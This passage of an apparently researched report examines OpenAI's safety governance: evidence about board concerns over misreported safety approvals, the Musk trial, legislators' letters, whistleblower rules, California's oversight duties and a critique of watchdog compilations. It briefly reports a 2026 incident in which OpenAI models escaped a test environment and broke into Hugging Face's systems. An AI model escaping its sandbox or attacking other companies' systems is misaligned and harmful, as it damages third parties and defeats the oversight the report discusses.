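Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. The secrecy was understandable, but it also kept the memo from anyone who could have corrected it.

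Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories, some of them third-hand. For example, the memo's claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out came from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. Sutskever didn't check it with Lightcap, and he didn't ask Brockman about a claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" him. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked why not, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

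He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to other people, including Bob McGrew, but he testified that he didn't know whether they had. He also called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale had reached a similar conclusion about the speed of the process.

The public knows mostly fragments of the memo, such as section titles and sentences that lawyers read aloud. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reviewed Sutskever's memos for The New Yorker, found no "smoking gun" and wrote that nobody had previously disclosed the memos in full. They described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text, a count that presumably includes the memo on Brockman. Some of the images were phone photographs, apparently taken that way to avoid detection on company devices.

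At the trial, Sutskever stood by his general view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI, according to Republic World.

### The six incidents

McCauley's deposition has the clearest list of what worried the board. A lawyer put six incidents to her one by one, and she agreed that each had played a part in the firing:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
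- His statement that the DSB had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements.
- His failure to disclose that a GPT-4 test had gone ahead in India without the DSB's review.
- His failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- His false report that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- His false report that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review.

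Heath published these answers in January 2026, so the lag before sworn evidence about the India test became public was about 38 months, not 41. The answer about the enhancements is also sworn evidence that Altman told the board all three were approved, but it does not confirm how many the DSB had actually approved.

These are mostly one-word answers to questions a lawyer had worded. They are good evidence of why the directors acted, which McCauley knew at first hand, and weaker evidence of the events themselves. She softened the first item, saying that the failure to add a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". On the fifth, Sutskever said in the public part of his deposition that he remembered discussing with Altman whether Toner should leave and had at one point supported it, but he couldn't recall the specifics.

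Three of the six incidents concern the DSB, so safety reviews had something to do with the firing. WilmerHale's finding on product safety does not rule that out.

According to Toner's deposition, the board candidates in the first incident included the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet and said he had contributed significantly to a deadlock. Altman's own candidates generally came from commercial start-ups. This looks less sinister if the board also lacked business experience, and Sutskever's testimony suggests it lacked experience of some kind.

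Toner also described an attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company, Quora, had a chatbot that ran on models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was excessive only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora wasn't doing. Brockman then gave a different reason. She inferred, fairly naturally, that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had become more active.

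There is also new evidence about the board that replaced them. McCauley testified that she had doubted Bret Taylor's ability to make "disinterested decisions" about Altman, who had earlier proposed him as a director. Farrow and Marantz quote a text in which Altman suggested to Nadella a board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, after which "bret handles the investigation". The old board did ask Taylor and Summers to serve, as they said, but Altman was evidently involved in choosing them too. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

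### Did GPT-4 Turbo skip its review?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing. A lawyer could have said in good faith that it didn't need its own review, because only models that crossed a capability threshold required one and the DSB had already reviewed GPT-4.

According to Murati, Altman told her that the legal department had decided this. When asked whether she understood him to have been telling the truth, she said, "No." *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon and found "misalignment" between his account and Altman's. Peters refers only to a new GPT model, but the memo and McCauley's testimony make it clear enough that this was GPT-4 Turbo.

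Murati can't know what Kwon said to Altman before she checked. Altman may have made up the advice, or he may have taken an offhand remark from Kwon as permission.

Kwon's Slack reply, which Farrow and Marantz quote, is probably the best evidence on this point: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". He wrote it to a colleague at the time, when he had no lawsuit in mind. Kwon clearly didn't think he had told Altman that the model was exempt. But he could have written the same thing if Altman had misunderstood him, so the message doesn't settle whether Altman lied. Kwon's sworn account of the conversation would help more than anything Murati could add.

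Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. Peters doesn't give the date or result of the review, so the DSB could have rushed it or approved the model with conditions. Still, Murati was the main witness against Altman on this point, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI released the model without a review.

Sutskever's memo doesn't contradict her. The title of its section on the episode, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", accuses Altman of misquoting a colleague, not of releasing an unreviewed model. Sutskever evidently thought it was important, since the section appears on the fourth of the memo's 52 pages, judging by the page numbers the lawyers read out.

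Eddy questioned him in detail about that section. He said that all its screenshots came from Murati, that he had never spoken to Kwon about it, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the DSB. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had thought he knew at the time, based on second-hand knowledge, which he now described as "an invitation for further investigation".

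The cross-examination was effective, but it weakened the memo more than the claim. Sutskever said he had not learned any facts that changed his view. Murati, who had first-hand knowledge, later told the jury much the same thing, and she told The New Yorker that everything she had shared was accurate. Eddy did establish that there are fewer independent witnesses than there seem to be. Sutskever and McCauley both relied on screenshots, and Sutskever's came from Murati, so their agreement adds little to her account and Kwon's message.

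It also makes the directors look careless, since Sutskever recalled no discussion among them about speaking to the people named in the memo.

An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal", which isn't a denial and is easier to defend if the model got its review. Altman's reported answers at the trial were more general. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman's lawyers later complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

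Murati didn't present it as a safety scandal either. She said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and that he had made a very hard job harder. She also criticised the board for firing him.

It is established that Altman gave Murati an account of the legal department's view that Kwon did not recognise, and that Murati checked it. According to her, the model then went to the DSB. It is still disputed whether Altman knew his account was false. This may have been an attempted bypass, and it could have succeeded if Murati had believed Altman without checking. It was not an actual bypass, because OpenAI did not act on the false account.

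### What Musk's expert had to assume

The day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, testified about a different version of these events. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case by then. Molo described circumstances that he expected to prove, and Schizer, who was not there to establish facts, said how a nonprofit's board should respond if they were true.

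According to Piedmont Exedra, one of these was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe.

The first half of that assumption conflicts with what Murati had said. The assumption seems to combine two incidents on McCauley's list. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 to the public without the DSB's review, in a test in India a year earlier. The false statement about legal advice concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Combining the incidents implies that Altman released an unreviewed model and lied to get it out, which is much worse than either incident alone. Molo may have mixed them up, or the reporter may have when summarising a long hypothetical question.

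Other coverage could easily lead readers to the same mistake. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Altman had incorrectly told Murati that the lawyers had "cleared a new AI model to bypass an internal safety board". This describes her testimony fairly, but a hurried reader would probably conclude that the model did bypass the board.

Schizer's opinion doesn't depend entirely on the error. A board should worry about a chief executive who misinforms his chief technology officer about whether a review is necessary. But firing him for that alone would be harder to justify, since the review went ahead and an honest misunderstanding is possible.

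### A verdict about the deadline

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and did not decide the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026).

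Therefore, no court has ruled on the GPT-4 enhancements, the India test or GPT-4 Turbo. The verdict does not clear Altman of misreporting reviews or show that the jury believed the testimony.

A win for Musk might not have revealed much about the DSB. The jurors would have had to decide whether his donations came with binding conditions and whether OpenAI broke them. In her closing argument, Eddy said that no testimony or document showed any restrictions on the donations. The jurors could have agreed or disagreed with her without forming an opinion about the DSB.

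Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It isn't clear whether he has done so. His company xAI filed an appeal there in July 2026, but in a separate trade-secret case against OpenAI, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). An appeal in the charity case would probably be mostly about the deadline, and the judges would be unlikely to determine what Kwon told Altman.

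### Musk's interest in the case

Musk owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. He asked the court to return OpenAI to nonprofit status and to remove Altman and Brockman from their roles. DW reported that he also sought about $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. Winning would still have helped him, because xAI would have faced a much weaker rival. Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

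OpenAI (2025) had made a similar argument in its counterclaims, alleging that Musk quit in 2018 because the other founders wouldn't give him control or merge OpenAI into Tesla, and that he gave far less than the $1 billion he had pledged. The exhibits support part of this. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", although he added that this would change quickly. At the trial, Axios reported, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but a former engineer claims that Musk's own company tried to avoid a required test.

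All of this is a good reason to distrust how Musk's lawyers framed the evidence, but a much weaker reason to distrust the evidence itself. Schizer's hypothetical question shows the problem with the framing, and Eddy complained that Musk's lawyers had handed Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted. But Musk didn't write Kwon's message, and OpenAI's lawyers had their own chance to question Sutskever. They questioned him well about the DSB, though they also spent some of their time on where the former directors lived and on Toner's links to Anthropic.

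The witnesses' interests probably matter more. Murati runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever runs one too, but he still had a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His testimony that Altman had lied therefore went against a very large financial interest. That makes it more believable as his honest opinion, but doesn't make up for his never having spoken to Kwon.

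## Letters from legislators, complaints to regulators and reporting duties

On 8 August 2024, twenty months before the Musk trial began, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Sam Altman for "a detailed accounting of all instances where OpenAI's products previously bypassed safety protocols". The Office of Senator Warren (2024) published their letter. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

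An individual member of Congress can't force a company to reply. Regulators can sometimes go further, and since late 2025 California has had an agreement with OpenAI and a law, both of which require some disclosure about safety.

### What five senators got

Brian Schatz and four other senators had written to Altman on 22 July 2024. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), contained twelve questions, mostly about promises. The senators asked whether OpenAI would still devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research. They also asked whether it would stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses, stop using share sales to punish critics, and let government agencies test its next model before release. They cited the New York Times article that had revealed the missing approval in India, but didn't ask about the approval.

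Jason Kwon answered for OpenAI within nine days. According to NDTV, he wrote that OpenAI would uphold the 20 percent promise over multiple years and would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Renewing the first commitment was strange, because OpenAI had dissolved the team to which it had promised the computing power. Altman wrote on X the next day that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company". That promise is much easier to keep, since such efforts could presumably include ordinary work on ChatGPT's content filters.

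Kwon's letter was more useful on the DSB. In a passage that Warren and Trahan quoted, he wrote that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". If OpenAI later released such a model without the DSB's approval, it could hardly claim that the approval was optional. But Warren and Trahan had to ask what the threshold was, so Kwon evidently hadn't given it, and outsiders still couldn't tell which releases needed approval.

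### Warren and Trahan's questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI in what circumstances it would allow a product to skip a safety review. They requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule a veto. They also asked how the Deployment Safety Board made decisions, how many reports OpenAI's internal hotline had received, and how many of those had reached the board of directors. A full and honest reply would have disclosed much of what Elon Musk's lawyers later spent months obtaining in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

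The letter contained almost no new information. The Verge reported in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) that it had received the letter exclusively, but the letter's footnotes mostly cite newspapers. Warren and Trahan relied on the Times article for the India test and on The Washington Post for the rushed testing of GPT-4o.

Letters that rely on press reports can repeat the reports' mistakes. Warren and Trahan cited a Reuters report on Q* for the claim that the board fired Altman partly over "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences". Helen Toner has since disputed that report.

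The letter also does not prove that Microsoft admitted to skipping the safety review. In one loosely worded question, Warren and Trahan refer to "Microsoft's admission" that it used an early version of GPT-4 in India "prior to safety approval". Read literally, this means Microsoft admitted both that it used the model and that it lacked approval. But earlier in the letter they say only that Microsoft had denied the test and then reversed course. Their source for the reversal is the same Times article that carried the denial, so the newspaper had presumably updated it online.

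OpenAI may have answered Warren and Trahan privately. Still, the contrast with the July letter makes sense, because the five senators gave the company a chance to announce commitments, while Warren and Trahan asked it to write down its own failures.

### A partial refusal

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 10 August, and OpenAI responded. Casar's letter, which his office published, asked among other things whether OpenAI tested models on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

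OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar (2026) sent the company a list of the questions it had not answered. Among other things, Casar asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had made that decision and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began. This is very close to asking whether the company had skipped a review. OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but according to Casar it declined to describe them or count the incidents.

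Outsiders can use Casar's list to see exactly which facts are missing, and it is a record that OpenAI was asked for them. The unanswered questions aren't evidence of a bypass. OpenAI could have had legal reasons to say little, and it had pointed Casar to its own technical account and to outside investigations.

### The complaint to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can do more than ask. On 1 July 2024 lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to its chair, Gary Gensler, about a formal complaint against OpenAI. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements with staff broke the law in four ways:

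- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that the government pays to whistleblowers.

An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations to the agency. The SEC has enforced this rule against much larger companies than OpenAI. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 over an agreement with problems similar to those in OpenAI's contracts. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already changing its contracts, so that other AI companies would take notice.

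The public learned of the confidential complaint in less than two weeks because the whistleblowers had also gone to Congress. The SEC did not release the complaint or the letter. The Washington Post got both from a congressional source, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, and published its article on 13 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office then gave the letter to the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported.

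OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, Legal Dive reported. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI had not yet published the policy.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's staff and requested records. He asked how often employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted those requests. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced.

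Neither OpenAI nor the SEC has publicly reported an outcome of the complaint. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have closed the matter, may still be working on it, or may never have opened a full investigation. The complaint was about the agreements that kept people quiet, not a particular safety review, so its success would have made it safer to report a bypass to the government but wouldn't have revealed one.

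### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October, OpenAI published the first version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) for staff. AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish such policies, says OpenAI did so after the revelations about its non-disparagement clauses. In August, Warren and Trahan had also asked for copies of OpenAI's employee handbook.

The timing suggests that OpenAI published the policy because of the pressure, though the company hasn't said so. But OpenAI introduced the anonymous hotline before Vox exposed the exit agreements in May 2024. Kwon told the senators that the hotline began in March, while OpenAI (2026) gives the date as April.

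OpenAI revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after California's new AI law took effect. The new version tells staff that they can report breaches of that law to the state's attorney general, so the law must have influenced at least that part. AIWI had also sent OpenAI's leaders its criticisms of the 2024 version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

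OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" and gaps in launch processes among the safety concerns that staff can raise. The compliance team then consults experts to find out whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. It can take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation. Intentional violations of safety policy count as misconduct and do lead to a formal investigation.

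This process could work well for a misreported approval, because a director or executive who received a false report clearly lacks good information. A skipped review could lead to a formal investigation if the compliance team thinks someone skipped it on purpose. An overruled objection would probably lead to no action, since the team can conclude that the appropriate people considered it and made a business decision. The public wouldn't hear about any of these cases. Staff are allowed to go to the authorities without telling OpenAI first, but confidentiality agreements still prohibit them from revealing trade secrets outside legally protected reports.

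### The agreement with California

In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities that operate in the state, agreed not to object in return for the promises OpenAI made in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

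Several of the agreement's terms strengthen the Safety and Security Committee. The company must give the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, so a launch against its order would break the agreement. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders.

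Bonta's office gets much less access to individual decisions. Senior managers must be available to meet with it every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations", advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before events such as a change of control. For those events, the state can demand documents and hire experts at OpenAI's expense. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a similar right to advance notice of significant governance changes. But the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to send California a record of its safety reviews or to report the committee's objections.

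The annual public report on progress toward the mission need not mention reviews. Outsiders know how the committee has used its power mostly from the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in the Musk trial. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, he said that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and that nobody had pushed back. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. This is encouraging, but the public doesn't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted more time.

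The agreement does little about misreported approvals. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get, but this doesn't help if managers give both boards the same false account. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so the committee may depend on executives for information, much as the 2023 board did.

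### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and applies to developers of the most advanced models. In findings quoted in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators said they wanted more transparency but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Certain developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

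The framework is the most useful of these for detecting bypasses, because a developer can face penalties for breaking its own framework, for example by skipping a review it requires. But each developer writes its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules. According to Not For Private Gain, this document is weaker than the Preparedness Framework because it doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and it applies largely to models released outside the company. If that reading is right, OpenAI could ignore the advisory group without breaking the rules that California enforces.

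A report published before release would have helped people like Deepa Gupta, who had no way of knowing which model was behind Sydney. A developer that gave an unreleased frontier model to a partner for public use today would arguably have to publish a report first. However, the law makes an exception for sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and a company would probably describe a small live trial as development or evaluation. The report also doesn't have to name the people who approved the release.

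Incident reports cover events such as serious harm or loss of control over a model, not a missing approval or a chatbot that insults people. The state also keeps the reports confidential.

The whistleblower provisions are probably more likely to reveal a bypass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says they protect people who tell regulators or their employers about dangers from catastrophic risk or violations of the law. Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) credits the law with requiring a secure internal channel and notices of employees' rights. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer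 who saw a product launch without its review might not qualify, and neither law firm's summary suggests that the law protects anyone who goes to a newspaper, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

The table applies each duty to the main kinds of bypass.

| Duty | Skipped review | Misreported approval | Overruled objection | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's approval right (memorandum) | If the committee notices | If someone checks with the committee | Yes, if the committee itself objected | Not necessarily |
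| Meetings with the state (memorandum) | If officials ask | Unlikely | If officials ask | Not necessarily |
| Published framework (SB 53) | Yes, if the framework requires the review | No | Only if the framework makes the objection binding | If the state takes action |
| Report before release (SB 53) | Unlikely | No | No | Only what the developer includes |
| Risk assessments and incident reports (SB 53) | Only if an incident leads to questions | No | Only if an incident leads to questions | Probably not |
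| Whistleblower protection (SB 53) | If a protected employee reports it | If a protected employee reports it | If it breaks the law or creates a catastrophic danger | Not directly |

"Yes" here means that the duty gives someone grounds to act. No one in the state government routinely compares a developer's framework with the minutes of its safety meetings, so even under the best of these duties, an insider usually has to report the problem.

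### Subpoenas and a state lawsuit

Bonta's office has since used stronger powers, serving a subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026 as part of an investigation that includes the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a watchdog's assessment of the company, reports that the Federal Trade Commission sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

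California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) links the suit to the attack on Hugging Face.

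Bonta's lawsuit could reveal much more about safety reviews than Musk's did, because OpenAI's safeguards are central to it. Musk's lawyers had to explain why the DSB mattered in a dispute over a charity. If Bonta's case reaches discovery, the state can ask who reviewed the tests and what the reviewers said. The public might still see little of this if the parties settle early or the court seals the documents.

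Bonta's office had a good reason to investigate, because OpenAI's models had attacked another company and that company had called the police. The India test had no comparable victim. A review that OpenAI skipped without visible consequences would be much less likely to lead to a subpoena.

### Protection outside California

Federal law gave AI employees little specific protection as of August 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worry AI staff aren't illegal. Most bypasses aren't illegal either, since a company that ignores its own safety board is usually breaking only its own promise, except where California's rules apply.

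They also say OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But other employees may be less willing to object if they think they could lose their jobs and be unable to prove why.

EU law can protect some people who go to the press. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, this protection may apply if the company or an authority failed to act on a report in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The first condition might help an employee whose company did not act on a warning about a skipped internal review, but only if the employee was reporting a possible breach of EU law,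 which skipping the review may not be. The Information reported that the EU's AI Act specifically requires protections for staff at AI companies, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions because those provisions could expose trade secrets.

Congress has considered bills that could increase disclosure or reduce it. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. Either draft could have weakened SB 53 before the law had led to much disclosure. By early December Congress had passed none of the major proposals, and the versions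 then under discussion would leave stronger state laws in place, according to the publication Transformer.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Audits could help most with misreported approvals, which California's reporting duties are bad at catching. An auditor with access to the records could compare what a chief executive told the board with what the reviewers decided, without waiting for an employee to tell a director privately.

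## The OpenAI Files and other watchdog compilations

Watchdog groups can't audit OpenAI's records, so they mostly work with what is already public. On 18 June 2025 two nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website that gathers complaints about the company. According to the Tech Oversight Project's launch press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the two groups used more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

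The groups divided the material into four areas: OpenAI's planned restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. They put the restructuring first. OpenAI had once capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment. The groups objected to its plan to remove the cap, and they believed the plan would weaken the nonprofit's control.

The OpenAI Files said the evidence suggested that OpenAI was avoiding transparency and giving safety practices a lower priority in its race to sell new models. Its home page supported this mainly with passages from Vox's report on the exit agreements and the June 2024 New York Times article. Neither passage mentions a skipped review, although the Times article was the first to report the missing approval in India.

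### Was any of it new?

*New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) lists the kinds of source used in the OpenAI Files as legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, called the Files "an archival project" in The Verge's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

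The groups mostly arranged existing material for the OpenAI Files and added some analysis, for instance of the restructuring plan. A few of the documents had once been internal, such as the exit agreements, but Vox had published those a year earlier. Some coverage still made the site sound like a leak, such as The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development*, which described it as a compilation of "internal documents".

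### Three claims and their sources

The groups quoted Vox accurately on the exit agreements, with a date and a link. But they didn't mention on the home page that OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, or that it had released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause within a week of Vox's first article. Someone who read only the home page could easily think the threat to cancel equity was still in force.

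The Times had written that insiders were blowing the whistle on "what they say is a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The groups reproduced that sentence under their own heading, "A Culture of Recklessness and Secrecy". The heading omits "what they say is", so it presents the insiders' allegation as the groups' own finding.

The third case is worse because the home page makes two quotations look as if they came from new interviews. One is Mira Murati's "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and the other is a similar remark by Ilya Sutskever. Both are attributed to The Atlantic and dated 15 May 2025. According to Nolan, the remarks come from an article by Karen Hao, and Murati made hers to staff in 2023. NASCUS was more careful in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, writing that Sutskever "reportedly said" his.

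Sutskever's later testimony makes his remark easy to believe. Murati's remark is harder to judge, because she later testified that her criticism of Altman was only about management. She may have changed her mind, or whoever passed it on may have left out the context.

### One account in many outlets

The Washington Post's story about the single week of testing for GPT-4o shows how a compiler can count the same evidence more than once. Sun Journal reprinted the story. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* and The Verge both retold it with the same anonymous quotation. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan then cited the Post in their letter to Altman. A search would find at least five sources, all relying on the same three unnamed people and one unnamed OpenAI representative.

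Details also change when other outlets repeat a story. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* kept OpenAI's denial that it had cut corners, but its headline shortened the testing period to "under one week". The Verge attributed the claim to "an anonymous source", which made the Post's evidence look weaker than it was.

The three GPT-4 enhancements are a harder case because two sets of reporters investigated them. In Keach Hagey's version, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, Helen Toner learned that the DSB had approved only one of the three. In Ronan Farrow's version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner asked for documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved. Both versions depend on what Toner found, so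 they probably come from a single witness. Farrow's mention of documentation is still useful, because DSB records would be much better evidence than a colleague's recollection.

A compiler should therefore count witnesses and documents rather than articles. The figure of 200 sources is very weak evidence of how many people saw anything themselves.

### What a compilation adds

The former directors argued that there were too many incidents for Altman's explanations to be believable, and a compilation suits that argument because it presents the incidents together. A rushed week of testing or a harsh contract could each be an ordinary mistake, and readers who learn of them a year apart in different newspapers will probably see them that way.

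A collection of concerns leaves out the reviews that went well. Reporters also watch OpenAI more closely than any of its rivals, so a critic could fill a long website with concerns about it even if its conduct were no worse than average.

In the best part of the Files, the groups compare OpenAI's old statements with its new ones, which doesn't require witnesses. In 2019 the company wrote that it had designed its structure to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it proposed a structure that would require it to "balance" shareholders' interests with others. Companies revise their web pages and readers forget, so a dated record like this is useful even to people who disagree with the compilers.

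Officials could also use the Files. Warren and Trahan's staff had to collect their footnotes from separate newspapers, and the Files would have saved them some of the work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reached their agreement with OpenAI four months after the site appeared, but crediting the Files with any of the terms would be a guess. Officials who rely on a compilation also risk repeating its mistakes.

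OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. It had answered many of the original stories, but it gave no new reply, so readers of the home page saw the accusations with few of OpenAI's answers.

The groups stated that they had received no money or help from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. They had good reason to mention Musk because he was suing OpenAI at the time. They didn't name their actual donors in the statement. The Midas Project says it relies on public donations and mostly unpaid volunteers.

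The groups' aims are a better reason for caution than their funding. Johnston told The Verge that the groups were asking readers to draw their own conclusions, but on the site they call the restructuring "the final unmasking" of OpenAI. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said in the press release that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". This advocacy doesn't make the quotations in the Files false, but it probably influenced which ones the groups chose.

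### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

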